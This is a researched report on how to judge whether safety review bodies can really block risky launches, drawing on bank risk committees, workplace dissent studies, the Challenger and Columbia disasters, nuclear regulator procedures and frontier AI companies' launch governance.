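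The Code of Federal Regulations' *Risk Committee Requirement for Bank Holding Companies* (2023) requires a bank's risk committee to meet at least quarterly and keep full records. Its chair can't have worked for the bank in the previous three years. The risk officer must report directly to both the committee and the chief executive, and the officer's pay must be consistent with an objective assessment of the bank's risks. The rule doesn't specify who may dismiss the officer or who sets the risk department's budget, so a bank could comply and still leave both decisions to the chief executive.

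Fewer banks may soon face such requirements. Berry (2026) reported in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* that the Federal Reserve plans to raise the size at which its tougher standards apply. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) has proposed raising the threshold for its risk-management standards from $50 billion to $700 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *OCC's Bank Threshold Change Puts System at Risk, Critics Warn* (2026).

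### Whom the risk officer reports to

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) is the most direct test of the reporting line. It found that banks whose risk officer reported to the board had better share returns and profitability in the crisis than those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. Its explanation is that chief executives want growth, which raises their pay and prestige, and may give risk a lower priority than the risk officer would.

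The result rests on very few banks. An earlier draft, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid's *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance During the Financial Crisis* (2010), describes a sample of 372 American banks, but the researchers collected reporting lines for only 85 of them, mostly larger ones. The risk officer reported to the board at seven of these banks and to the chief executive at six. The regressions used as few as 54 banks and as many as 26 explanatory variables, so one or two unusual banks could have changed the result a lot.

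In the full sample of 372 banks, about 8% had a committee devoted to risk, and about 13% had a risk officer on the executive board. Neither was associated with better share returns. In the smaller sample, banks whose committees met more often did better, but having a committee was not in itself an advantage.

### How much standing the risk officer has

An officer can report to the board on paper and still have little influence. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, tried to measure that influence at 72 American bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. Their index combined six facts about each bank:

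- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether the person was among the five best-paid executives
- how the person's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the risk committee had worked in finance
- whether the committee met more often than average

The index measures much of what a reporting line is supposed to provide, though not the reporting line itself. Between 1995 and 2010, banks had a chief risk officer about 81% of the time, but the officer was among the five best-paid executives only about 21% of the time. By 2008 every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer, so the title no longer distinguished one bank from another.

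Ellul and Yerramilli then looked at how far each bank's shares fell on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. The average fall was 4.7%. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher on the index had smaller falls the following year, by 5.4% in a comparison across banks and by 13.2% in a comparison of each bank with itself over time. These differences correspond to an average fall of about 4.4% or 4.1% instead of 4.7%. The difference is modest for one bank but could matter a good deal across a banking system.

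Becht, Bolton and Roell (2026) report in *Bank Governance* that the officer's pay relative to the chief executive's was the most important part of the index. But American companies must disclose pay only for their five best-paid executives, so Ellul and Yerramilli had to assume a figure for most of the others. High pay may also be a sign of influence rather than its source, in which case giving a weak officer a raise would not make them more influential.

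Banks with a higher index before the crisis had better share returns during it, but the index was not linked to returns in ordinary years. An executive could therefore weaken the risk officer in an ordinary year without visibly hurting shareholders' returns. A safety review body may have the same problem, because its value is hardest to see when nothing has gone wrong for a while.

### Cautious banks may choose both

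A bank with cautious leaders might take fewer risks and also give its risk officer more standing. The officer could then look effective without having changed any decisions. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this possibility in what banks did after the Russian financial crisis of 1998. The banks that suffered most did not strengthen their risk controls most, and their controls stayed weaker than other banks' in the following years. This suggests that banks were not learning from experience, and that a bank's attitude to risk is fairly fixed and affects both its lending and its risk department.

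Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the effect of an attitude only if that attitude never changes. A frightened board might, for example, cut lending and promote the risk officer in the same month. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further tests and concluded that changes in attitude couldn't explain the whole result, but they said the two explanations were very difficult to separate.

Dodd-Frank provided a better test, because it forced committees and risk officers on banks that had not chosen them. In *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues compared banks that had to change when the law passed with banks that already complied, and banks just above the $10 billion threshold with banks just below it. They found no evidence that either the committee or the officer affected risk. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog, they ran 120 versions of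 the analysis, and risk was significantly lower in 3% of them and significantly higher in 14%. Chance alone could produce about as many favourable results.

The 2019 draft of *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* found strong evidence that banks became less risky after the law passed. Anyone who had only compared banks before and after they appointed a risk officer might have credited the officer with a change that had other causes.

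This is the strongest causal evidence on risk committees, and it is discouraging. But it concerns whether a bank has a committee or an officer, and we can learn little from it about whom the officer reports to. A reluctant bank can appoint someone with the right title and ignore them. A bank's risk is also an imperfect measure of how well its committee works, because directors who trust the bank's controls may reasonably let it take more risk.

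Banks that chose to have a committee had somewhat better results, but only in some respects. Among banks with more than $10 billion in assets, those that set one up before 2010 and later appointed members with risk expertise had fewer bad loans, whereas those that set one up in 2010 or later did not become less risky. Perhaps a committee works only where the directors want it to, or perhaps directors who want one would have been careful anyway.

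A safety review body's presence on an organisation chart is weak evidence of its influence. Its reporting line is more promising to check, but the evidence that reporting lines have an effect comes from comparisons that can't rule out cautious leadership as the real cause.

### When the board wants the risk too

Moving the reporting line from the chief executive to the board helps only if the two want different things. Becht and colleagues argue that in banking they often don't. Directors answer to shareholders, who can gain from risks that leave depositors, other lenders and taxpayers worse off.

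They illustrate this with a bank that has $30 in assets and owes its creditors $30. The bank can spend $10 on a project with a 10% chance of returning $80 and a 90% chance of returning nothing. If the project succeeds, the bank has $100 and the shareholders keep $70, so they gain $7 on average. If it fails, the bank has only $20 and the creditors lose $10, so they lose $9 on average. The project therefore loses $2 on average, yet a board that faithfully served the shareholders would approve it. A risk officer who accurately reported the danger to that board might only help it see how good the gamble was for shareholders.

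Several findings fit this argument. Becht and colleagues cite one study in which banks whose independent directors had more financial expertise took more risk before the crisis, and another in which financial firms with more independent boards lost more during it. Aebi and colleagues also found lower share returns at banks with more independent boards. But Becht and colleagues also report that state-owned German banks, whose boards included political appointees with little financial knowledge, lost three times as much as private ones. Freeing directors from shareholders is evidently not enough if they don't understand what they are approving.

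When a product's harms would fall mostly on outsiders, anyone checking the reporting line should find out who is at the end of it and what they would gain from a launch. If directors hold shares that would rise sharply in value after a launch, reporting to them may be little better than reporting to the chief executive.

### How often boards say no

Knowing how often an ordinary board objects makes it easier to tell whether a particular board has started objecting less. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011), in *What do Boards Really Do?*, read the minutes of board and committee meetings at eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. The boards disagreed with the chief executive on 3.3% of issues, asked for more information or an update on 8%, and took some initiative of their own on 8.1%. In 99% of cases, they were shown only one option.

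The last figure may be the most useful for judging a reporting line. If directors see only one proposal, whoever prepares it has already rejected the alternatives, such as a smaller launch or a later one. The directors can still refuse, but refusing a finished plan is a much bigger step than choosing the more cautious of two plans.

Still, at 63% of meetings, these boards asked for more information, took an initiative, or voted differently from what the chief executive wanted. Disagreement may also have taken place before the meetings. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach suggest that chief executives with small boards find it easier to win directors over in advance. They also describe two chief executives whose boards had clearly forced them out, although public information did not show this.

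These rates give a rough idea of how much silence should cause concern. If a board disagrees on 3.3% of issues, and each issue is independent of the others, it has a 37% chance of getting through 30 issues without disagreeing. That chance falls to 5% after about 90 issues. Requests for information are more common, so the chance of seeing none falls to 5% after about 36 issues. Three meetings in a row without any of the three kinds of activity would happen about 5% of the time.

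Someone checking a review body after a departure should therefore count questions as well as refusals, but a fall from eight requests per hundred issues to four could easily be chance. The Israeli rates are only a starting point, because those boards dealt with all kinds of company business, and a body that reviews only dangerous launches ought to object more often. The body's own earlier minutes are a better baseline, if available.

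### HBOS, Lehman Brothers and Silicon Valley Bank

HBOS, a large British bank, dismissed Paul Moore, its head of group regulatory risk, a few years before it needed a rescue in 2008. Moore said he had warned the board that the bank was growing too fast for its controls. Becht and colleagues cite a 2009 House of Commons committee report for the allegation that HBOS made its risk officer redundant for questioning the level and types of risk it was taking. HBOS denied this. It had asked its auditor, KPMG, to investigate, and KPMG sided with the bank.

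In 2013, a parliamentary commission that examined the failure of HBOS concluded that the bank's central risk department was weak by design. The department had low standing compared with the lending divisions, and the directors who ran it lacked the expertise to challenge them. This conclusion matters more for judging a reporting line than the dispute over Moore's dismissal. Moore worked largely on whether the bank followed its regulator's rules, including how it sold its products, but the heaviest losses came from corporate lending, so HBOS could have kept him and still failed.

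The objection and the eventual losses are more closely linked at Lehman Brothers, the American investment bank that went bankrupt in September 2008. Becht and colleagues recount that the bankruptcy examiner, Anton Valukas, documented senior managers routinely overriding the firm's risk limits and disregarding its risk managers' concerns. In 2007 Lehman removed its chief risk officer and its head of fixed income, reportedly because they opposed building up risky investments that would be hard to sell. Managers were already overriding the limits, so the removals were probably as much a result of the weak reporting line as a cause of what followed.

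Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022. The Federal Reserve's review blamed the bank's directors and managers for mishandling two basic risks, rising interest rates and the sudden loss of deposits. It also blamed the Fed's own supervisors for not acting forcefully enough. The review's main conclusions did not single out the vacancy, which can't have started the trouble because the bank had breached its own interest-rate limits on and off since 2017.

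In 2022 the bank responded to one such breach by changing its model's assumptions about how long depositors would keep their money there, which lowered the measured risk but not the actual risk. A risk officer with enough standing might have rejected the change. The episode also shows why a committee that relies on management's figures can receive a reassuring report while the danger is growing.

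The bank had a risk committee throughout. Today's General Counsel's *Is Deference to Risk Committees Hazardous?* (2023) notes that Signature Bank and First Republic, which failed in the same months, also had risk committees. It cites a commentator's theory that other directors leave risk to the committee and stop thinking about it themselves. The theory is plausible, but nearly all large American banks had risk committees by then, including the many that survived.

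The three failures are useful as examples of what executives can do to a reviewer whose position depends on them, but they are too few to show how often a weak reporting line leads to disaster.

### Signs of a weak reporting line

The reporting line is weak if the executive under review controls something that the reviewers need to object. The signs below start with those that have the most evidence, though none of that evidence comes from a safety review body that had just lost a dissenter.

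- **Pay and position.** The executive decides the reviewers' bonuses, or can dismiss them without anyone else's agreement. It helps to find out whether bonuses depend on launching on time, and what happened to the last reviewer who opposed a launch. The bank studies link a risk officer's standing to lower risk, and the removals at Lehman show how an executive team can use this power. A requirement that independent directors approve any dismissal would be some protection, provided they have no stake in the launch.
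- **Information.** Everything the reviewers see passes through the executive or the executive's staff. The chairs of 14 American bank risk committees, interviewed in 2017, generally relied on direct contact with the risk officer, and many committees also met the officer without the chief executive present. A review body whose members can't do the same with the people who run the tests has a weak line, whatever its charter says. Another bad sign is a change in how the organisation measures a risk just after the risk has exceeded a limit.
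- **Agenda.** The executive decides which launches the body reviews, when it reviews them, and which options it considers. The Israeli minutes show how common it is for directors to see only one option, so that alone isn't alarming. It is more worrying if members have asked for an alternative and not received one, or if the review regularly takes place after the company has announced a launch date. Bank committees can also lose control of their time in a more innocent way, since the chairs interviewed in 2017 said that regulatory matters took up about half of their meetings.
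- **Budget.** The reviewers need the executive's permission to pay for another test or an outside expert. None of the bank studies measured this, so the case for checking it rests on common sense. A simple check is to ask when the body last paid for work that the project team didn't want, and who approved the spending.

The check should also cover vacancies, because the executive can weaken the review by taking a long time to replace a reviewer who leaves. A vacancy of a few months may only mean that good candidates are scarce. But if launches continue at the usual pace in the meantime, someone should be able to name the person who has the authority to object to them, and that person should not be the executive who wants them to go ahead.

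## How to check whether dissent is tolerated: evidence from spaceflight, nuclear regulation and workplace studies

A review body can keep its sceptics and answer to an independent board, yet still hear few objections because its members expect that objecting will hurt their careers or change nothing. These expectations are harder to check than a membership list or an organisation chart. Surveys of ordinary workplaces give some idea of what makes people speak up, and two space shuttle disasters show what can happen to an objection after someone raises it.

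### Fear and futility

Much of this research concerns psychological safety, which Edmondson (1999) defined in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* as a team's shared belief that members can safely take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or disagreeing. It differs from cohesion, since people who like each other may still be reluctant to disagree.

Edmondson surveyed 51 teams at a manufacturing company and asked people outside each team to rate it. Teams that felt safer asked for more feedback and discussed their errors more openly. Psychological safety accounted for 63% of the variation between teams in how much of this behaviour members reported, and 35% of the variation in outsiders' ratings. The second figure is more trustworthy because, for the first, the same people described both the safety and the behaviour.

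Members of the same team tended to agree about how safe it was to speak up, but teams within the company differed a good deal. A company-wide survey average could therefore look healthy even if the members of one review body were afraid to dissent. In one of the weaker teams, a member complained that the leader "doesn't want to know if things aren't going well". When members of a stronger team were unsure about a part they had made, they asked outsiders to look at it without telling them what the worry was. A review body could do the same with a test result.

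*Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021) combined the results of 162 papers to compare speaking up with deliberately holding back. The two were only weakly related (a correlation of −0.15), so people who speak up often are only slightly less likely to be withholding something else, and someone who raises ten small problems may still be withholding a large one.

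Speaking up depended mostly on whether people thought it would make a difference. This belief accounted for 67% of the variation that the analysis could predict, compared with 28% for psychological safety. Psychological safety mattered more for holding back, where it accounted for 85% and the belief for 11%. A six-month study of employees gave similar results, and people's beliefs predicted their later behaviour rather than the other way round.

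Members of an advisory body can therefore stop dissenting even if nobody has punished a dissenter. If management overrules the body every time, members may reasonably conclude that objecting is a waste of effort. Protecting them from retaliation would not fix this, and members who are afraid to object would still need that protection even if they saw that objections change decisions.

Members who stay silent may also be more likely to burn out. A later meta-analysis, *Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice* (2025), found that burnout was more strongly associated with silence than with speaking up. The evidence mostly concerns emotional exhaustion rather than resignations, but it is a reason to worry about the quiet members who remain after a dissenter leaves.

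### How managers encourage or discourage objections

In *Sounds of Silence*, Morrison and Milliken describe how people throughout an organisation can come to believe that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. Managers who dislike bad news stop asking for it and react badly when they get it. Employees talk to one another and draw conclusions, often from second-hand stories. Managers may then mistake the resulting silence for agreement. The paper cites a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly.

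Some silence is normal, however. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 employees in various industries, and 85% of them had kept quiet about a concern at work. So if a member of a review body once held back a concern, that is weak evidence of a problem. It matters more whether members hold back concerns that could stop a launch.

Managers' behaviour has a modest effect on whether employees speak up, at least in restaurants. Detert and Burris (2007), in *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice*, surveyed 3,149 crew members at a restaurant chain, then followed 223 shift managers for ten months. Leadership explained an extra 6% of the variation in speaking up in the first study, and an extra 2% in the second, which controlled for how much people had spoken up before. The most consistent influence was whether managers visibly welcomed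 input, which an open-door policy does not guarantee.

Detert and Burris suspected that the effect might be larger elsewhere, because restaurant workers can easily take their skills to another employer. People with specialised skills and few alternatives have more to fear from a hostile manager. Safety researchers who are in demand may be closer to the restaurant workers than to engineers at a town's only large employer.

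The most recent meta-analysis, Chen and Chen's (2026) *A meta-analytic structural equation modeling analysis of the relationship between voice behavior, and other variables*, reports a much stronger link. It pooled 11 Taiwanese studies and found a correlation of 0.463 (about 21% of the variation) between speaking up and transformational leadership, in which leaders inspire staff with a vision and pay attention to their individual development. But the correlation doesn't allow for people's earlier behaviour, and Chen and Chen suggest that outspoken employees may bring out better leadership. In the restaurants, transformational leadership no longer had an effect once the researchers allowed for how much people had spoken up before, whereas openness still had one. A review body therefore probably needs a chair who asks for objections and takes them well, even if the chief executive is inspiring.

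### What happens to people who object

*Voice Echoes* (Nieberle and Fladerer, 2025), a review of 163 articles, found that managers generally rated employees who spoke up as better performers. But managers were less receptive to warnings about harm than to suggestions for improvement, and they felt more threatened when an employee spoke up in public or went over their heads. An objection to a launch is usually a warning, made in a meeting, about a plan that somebody senior already supports. A company can therefore sincerely praise staff for their ideas and still treat those who object to launches badly.

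Figures on retaliation are old or indirect, and most concern people who report misconduct rather than people whose job is to object. Case IQ's *The Rise of Retaliation* cites a 2011 American survey in which 22% of employees who had reported misconduct said they had experienced retaliation, a term that can cover anything from a snub to a dismissal. Case IQ sells software for handling such reports. One in five is a reasonable starting guess for how many people who report misconduct face retaliation, but the rate for members of a safety committee may be very different.

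Evidence that people fear retaliation is easier to find than proof that retaliation occurred. *New Study Shines Light on Chilling Effect of Whistleblower Retaliation* (Schweller, 2024) reports that more than 80% of finance professionals who had seen or suspected financial crime kept quiet about it. Nearly half of those who kept quiet cited fear of retaliation. The rest did not, which is consistent with Sherf and colleagues' finding that fear only partly explains silence.

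Employees also fear retaliation from coworkers. In the typical country surveyed by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, 15% of employees who saw misconduct and didn't report it cited this fear. Loyalty can also keep people silent. Carnegie Mellon University describes a study of nearly 3,000 US federal employees who knew of wrongdoing by another government employee. When the wrongdoer belonged to their own group, people in more cohesive groups were less likely to report it. So reviewers who used to work on the product team may be slow to challenge old friends there, even if they speak freely to one another.

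There is less evidence on how colleagues react after they see someone suffer for objecting. Morrison and Milliken give the example of an employee who disagrees openly and soon afterwards misses an expected promotion. Coworkers may decide that the disagreement was the reason and spread that explanation, whether or not it is true. Morrison and Milliken offer this as theory and did not measure it. If they are right, a company that removes a dissenter for an unrelated reason may still frighten other employees unless it can explain the decision convincingly.

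### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its seven crew. Hot gas had escaped from a joint in one of its booster rockets because the rubber O-rings had not sealed properly in the cold. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, chaired by William Rogers, published a detailed account of the evening before the launch.

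Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, held a teleconference with NASA managers that night. Its engineers, including Roger Boisjoly, advised against launching with the seals colder than 53°F (12°C), the temperature on the coldest flight so far. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center objected strongly. One said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

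Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour. Two engineers argued again against launching. A senior manager then told the vice president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Without polling the engineers, four managers agreed to recommend launching. When the call resumed, Thiokol gave NASA the new recommendation, and none of the engineers in the room objected. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, still argued for a delay and refused to sign the approval, so a manager in Utah signed it.

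The NASA officials who made the final launch decision did not know about the original recommendation or the engineers' continued opposition to the launch. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Boisjoly testified that the engineers had been expected to prove the launch was unsafe, whereas normally they had to prove it was safe.

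The engineers might have come closer to proving their case with a different chart. The discussion of past damage focused on flights with damaged seals, one of which had launched on a warm day. The commission later looked at every flight, including those without damage. Heat had damaged seals on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven with damage would be about 0.3%. The commission had hindsight, but the data were available that night.

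McDonald and Boisjoly both testified to the commission, and Thiokol then took away some of their responsibilities. After protests from the commission and Congress, the company put McDonald in charge of redesigning the joint. Boisjoly went on leave and did not return. Other Thiokol employees deciding whether to speak up could see how both men had been treated, and that McDonald's situation improved only after outside pressure.

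### Groupthink or accepted risk

Challenger became a standard example of groupthink. In 1989 James Esser and Joanne Lindoerfer coded statements in the commission's report and found about twice as many that fitted Janis's theory as contradicted it. Dissenters came under pressure, and information did not reach the people at the top. But the commission wrote its report after the disaster, so the coding has the same hindsight problem as the other case studies of groupthink.

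In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued instead that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules. Engineers first found damage to the O-rings after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They analysed it and judged that the seals had enough margin, and the shuttle kept flying. Each safe return made the next case of damage look more ordinary. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which a group gradually accepts something it would once have treated as a warning.

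On her account, the final conference was a fairly normal NASA argument. The agency's culture required quantitative evidence, but the engineers had a strong worry and incomplete data. Once Thiokol changed its recommendation, Marshall's managers saw no rule that required them to report the dispute to their superiors. The call included 34 people at three sites, a very different group from the close-knit one that Janis had in mind.

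Vaughan's explanation fits the long history better, because groupthink on one evening can't account for years of accepted damage. But there is still evidence of pressure in Thiokol's private discussion, and the commission criticised Marshall's habit of trying to resolve serious problems internally instead of reporting them upwards. The two explanations suggest different remedies. Another outspoken engineer might have helped if the trouble was groupthink, but would have faced the same demand for proof if the trouble was that the risk had been accepted. Reviewers can check for accepted risk by looking back through several launches to see whether a result that once required an explanation has become routine.

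### The missing images of Columbia

On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the left wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. The shuttle broke up on its return on February 1, killing all seven people aboard. During the flight, engineers had tried to find out how badly the wing was damaged.

The engineers assessing the damage to Columbia wanted pictures from military satellites or telescopes. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced three requests for images, none of which produced any. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, tried to find out who had a formal requirement for the images. The engineers had sent their request through the engineering department instead of the mission's managers. Ham did not find it, and the effort to get pictures ended.

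Rodney Rocha, a leader of the engineering team, wrote an email calling the decision wrong and close to irresponsible. He showed it to a colleague but didn't send it, and later said he had not wanted to go over his superiors' heads. No manager had threatened him, so a count of punished dissenters would not include his case.

The board found that the engineers again had to prove that the situation was unsafe. They needed pictures to show that the damage was serious enough to justify taking pictures. NASA's safety staff attended the relevant meetings but did not press the issue. Foam had come off on more than 80% of the earlier flights for which pictures existed, so managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. Vaughan, who contributed to the board's report, saw the same pattern as in 1986.

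Pictures might not have saved the crew. The board considered a rescue by another shuttle, Atlantis, and judged it difficult but possible if NASA had recognised the damage early. The failure still tells us something about dissent, because a request for information is a very mild objection and the organisation could not give it a clear answer.

In both cases, some people spoke up and it made no difference. Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025) note in *Safety listening in organizations* that failure to listen to people who raise concerns often contributes to safety incidents. A check on whether dissent is tolerated should therefore ask whether people feel free to object, and also trace their objections through to the person who decides.

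### NASA's dissent procedure

The Columbia board recommended an independent technical authority, with its own funding and no responsibility for schedules or costs. NASA eventually set up separate authorities for engineering, safety and crew health. Their representatives work alongside a project but answer to a different chain of command.

NASA also wrote a procedure for disagreements. A person who is asked to support a decision can agree, disagree but accept it, or formally dissent. If they formally dissent, the two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons. They jointly present this to the next level of management and of the technical authority, and an unresolved dispute can go as far as the NASA administrator. The option to disagree but accept the decision is useful because it records a doubt without forcing a confrontation.

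The shuttle Discovery's July 2006 flight, which returned safely, shows how open disagreement can work. At the June readiness review, NASA's chief engineer and chief safety officer both recommended against launching because foam might still come off part of the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them and publicly explained why. The two officials did not appeal, partly because the crew could have waited for rescue on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged.

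The safe return doesn't prove that Griffin was right, but everyone knew who had objected and who had overruled them, which was not true in 1986. The objectors also kept their jobs. But they were NASA's most senior engineer and safety officer, and a junior analyst might not have been able to disagree as safely.

It is much harder to say how well the procedure works in general, because NASA does not regularly publish how many formal dissents it receives or how many change a decision. A consultancy's survey in early 2004 found that staff did not feel fully comfortable raising safety concerns with management. The survey took place just after a disaster and before the new arrangements had settled in, so it provides a baseline but can't show whether the later procedure reduced that discomfort.

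### Non-concurrence and differing opinions at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American nuclear plants, has two main procedures for staff dissent. The first, non-concurrence, applies while a document is still a draft. An employee who disagrees with it writes down the reasons, and managers respond in writing. The official responsible for signing the document receives the exchange before deciding, and can sign despite the objection.

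The second procedure, the differing professional opinion, lets an employee challenge a position the agency has already adopted. A panel of three, including one member chosen from names the employee proposed, examines the objection. A senior manager then decides, and the employee can appeal. This procedure gives the objector a more independent hearing than non-concurrence does, but non-concurrence is better suited to stopping a mistake in time.

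Michael Peck, formerly the senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used both. He argued that new information about nearby earthquake faults meant the plant was not meeting the terms of its licence, and that it should shut down until its owner resolved the question. The NRC rejected his differing opinion in 2014, and then his appeal. The result alone doesn't show whether he lost after a fair hearing or the process was a formality. It would help to know whether the panel examined his technical argument and whether a neutral engineer would find the panel's answer convincing.

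The NRC receives a handful of differing professional opinions in a typical year, from a staff of roughly 3,000. This low number is ambiguous, like a research review board's low refusal rate, because staff may be settling most disagreements earlier or may be afraid to file. The agency publishes many completed cases if the employee agrees, so outsiders can study individual outcomes. But it doesn't regularly publish a success rate, and one would be hard to define, since a panel can reject an employee's main claim and still recommend changes.

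The agency's own 2018 study of reprisal and chilling effects found that some employees feared using these procedures and that some who had used them believed doing so had harmed their careers. These employees may be wrong about why they received a poor appraisal or missed a promotion, but even a mistaken belief helps predict whether colleagues will object.

### Signs that a body does not tolerate dissent

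The simplest sign that dissent is no longer tolerated is that objections have disappeared from the minutes. A comparison of the minutes before and after a dissenter's departure should leave out that person's own objections, because those were bound to stop. If other members had recorded an objection in 30% of reviews before the departure and nothing else has changed, nine reviews in a row without one would happen only about 4% of the time. Such a run might still mean that the launches have become safer or that the secretary writes shorter minutes, so the next step is to ask members privately whether they raised anything that the minutes omit.

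Two more questions are worth asking at the same time: whether an objection would harm the person who made it, which measures fear, and whether it would change anything, which measures futility. On a body of five, even anonymous answers may be easy to trace, so someone from outside the organisation should collect them and report only what cannot identify a member. If nobody can name a decision that an objection changed in the past two years, members have good reason to think objecting is futile.

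A more serious sign is that the burden of proof has moved onto the objector. At Thiokol and during the Columbia mission, managers wanted proof of danger before they would stop, but were ready to go ahead without proof of safety. The minutes may show this. If members question a sceptic's data for an hour and accept the project team's in five minutes, they are holding the sceptic to a higher standard. An objector should have to give reasons, because otherwise any passing worry could stop a launch. But a request for another test should need much less support than a request for a block, and if the test is refused, the lack of data should not later count against the objector. Writing down the required evidence before the results come in makes it harder to shift the burden afterwards.

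Another check is to compare how pay, duties and meeting invitations changed for the last few objectors after they objected with how they changed for colleagues who had supported the launch. With only one or two objectors, this can't establish retaliation, but it can show what the remaining members have seen.

Finally, people may raise concerns only outside the chain of command. In 2016 seven NRC engineers petitioned their own agency as private citizens, through a procedure meant for the public, about a flaw in the electrical systems of nearly all American nuclear plants. An observer would want to know why the internal route had not satisfied them. The NRC looks for similar signs at the plants it regulates. In March 2016 it warned the owner of the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee that control room staff did not feel free to raise safety concerns.

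An outside complaint does not always mean that the internal route has failed, since some people go to a regulator or a journalist first because they distrust every manager or because the law requires it. The evidence of failure is much stronger if several people with good records tried the internal route and got no answer, or if concerns keep reaching outsiders while the review body's minutes contain none.

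## Who can block a launch at the frontier AI companies, and what they have blocked

It is harder to check who sits on a review body, whom it reports to and how well it tolerates dissent at the frontier AI companies than at hospitals or banks, because the companies publish so little about who reviews their models. OpenAI is a partial exception, because two state attorneys general got it to put its board committee's powers in writing, and the committee's chair answered a question in court, during a lawsuit, that he had earlier declined to answer for a journalist.

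### Six companies compared

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI have each published a safety framework, a policy on which dangers the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. The table draws on the versions published in 2025, OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general and that company's later appointments. Companies revise these policies often, so entries may need checking against the current text. "Not public" means the company's framework does not settle the point.

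| Company and body | Members | Who appoints and removes them | Whom they answer to | Does a refusal bind? | Who may overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group (SAG) | Staff; names not public | Company leadership | Company leadership | No | Chief executive or a delegate |
| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee (SSC) | Directors of the nonprofit, chaired by Zico Kolter | Nonprofit's board; removal terms not public | Nonprofit's board | Yes for releases; wider scope not public | Not public |
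| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Officer | One executive (Jared Kaplan, named in 2024) | Not public | Chief executive and board | Decides jointly with the chief executive | Not public |
| Anthropic: board of directors | Mostly outside directors, with some executives | Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority | Shareholders and the Trust | Hears of a launch decision beforehand; its approval is not a condition | Not public |
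| Anthropic: Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees with no financial stake | Existing trustees choose new ones | No one in management | Has no vote on launches | A large enough majority of shareholders can change its powers |
| Google DeepMind: safety councils | Led by senior executives; full lists not public | Not public | Not public | Yes, for models that reach a danger threshold | Not public |
| Microsoft: executives in charge of AI governance | Not public | Not public | Not public | Yes, they make the final decision | Not public |
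| Meta: a leadership team | Not public | Not public | Not public | Yes, it can withhold approval | Not public |
| xAI: individual "risk owners" | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |

The easiest check after a dissenter leaves is to see who remains, but outsiders can't do this at Microsoft, Meta or xAI. A sceptic could leave Meta's leadership team without anyone outside noticing, because there is no public list of its members. Google DeepMind has named the leaders of its councils, including its chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, and its cofounder Shane Legg. People that senior can object without much fear for their jobs, as NASA's chief engineer did in 2006, but they also share responsibility for releasing products.

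A binding decision is also a weaker check when the people who make it belong to the management that wants the launch. Microsoft's 2025 framework included a strong promise to pause development and deployment if the company found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce, but executives decide whether that condition has been met. Most or all members of OpenAI's SSC, Anthropic's board and Anthropic's Trust are outside management, but of the three only the SSC has a published power to stop a launch.

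### Anthropic's officer, board and trust

Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough for release. The officer also receives staff reports of possible breaches of the policy and passes serious ones to the board. In 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a cofounder and its chief science officer. He has the kind of standing that the bank studies linked to lower risk, and he understands the evidence. But he also helps lead the research that he reviews, and Anthropic hasn't made public what happens if he and the chief executive disagree.

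Before a launch goes ahead, the two share their decision and the reports behind it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The directors can then object, but the policy doesn't require their approval. The Trust's trustees can elect a majority of the directors, who can replace the chief executive, but that could take months and a launch decision may take days. The Trust is better protected against the quiet loss of a sceptic, because the trustees, not management, choose their successors.

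From 2023, Anthropic's policy committed the company not to train or release models above a given level of danger until it had matching safeguards, even if that meant pausing alone. Anthropic dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026. Under the new version, it would delay development if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Kaplan argued that stopping while others raced ahead would not help anyone.

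He may be right, since a pause by the most careful company could leave less careful ones in the lead. But the change makes a dissenter's task harder. Under the old policy, a dissenter could point to a threshold and a missing safeguard. Now they may also have to show that Anthropic is ahead, which colleagues can dispute without discussing whether the model is safe. Dissenters need a written rule to appeal to, and a rule with more conditions is easier to get around. The new policy does add regular published risk reports, which give outsiders more to criticise.

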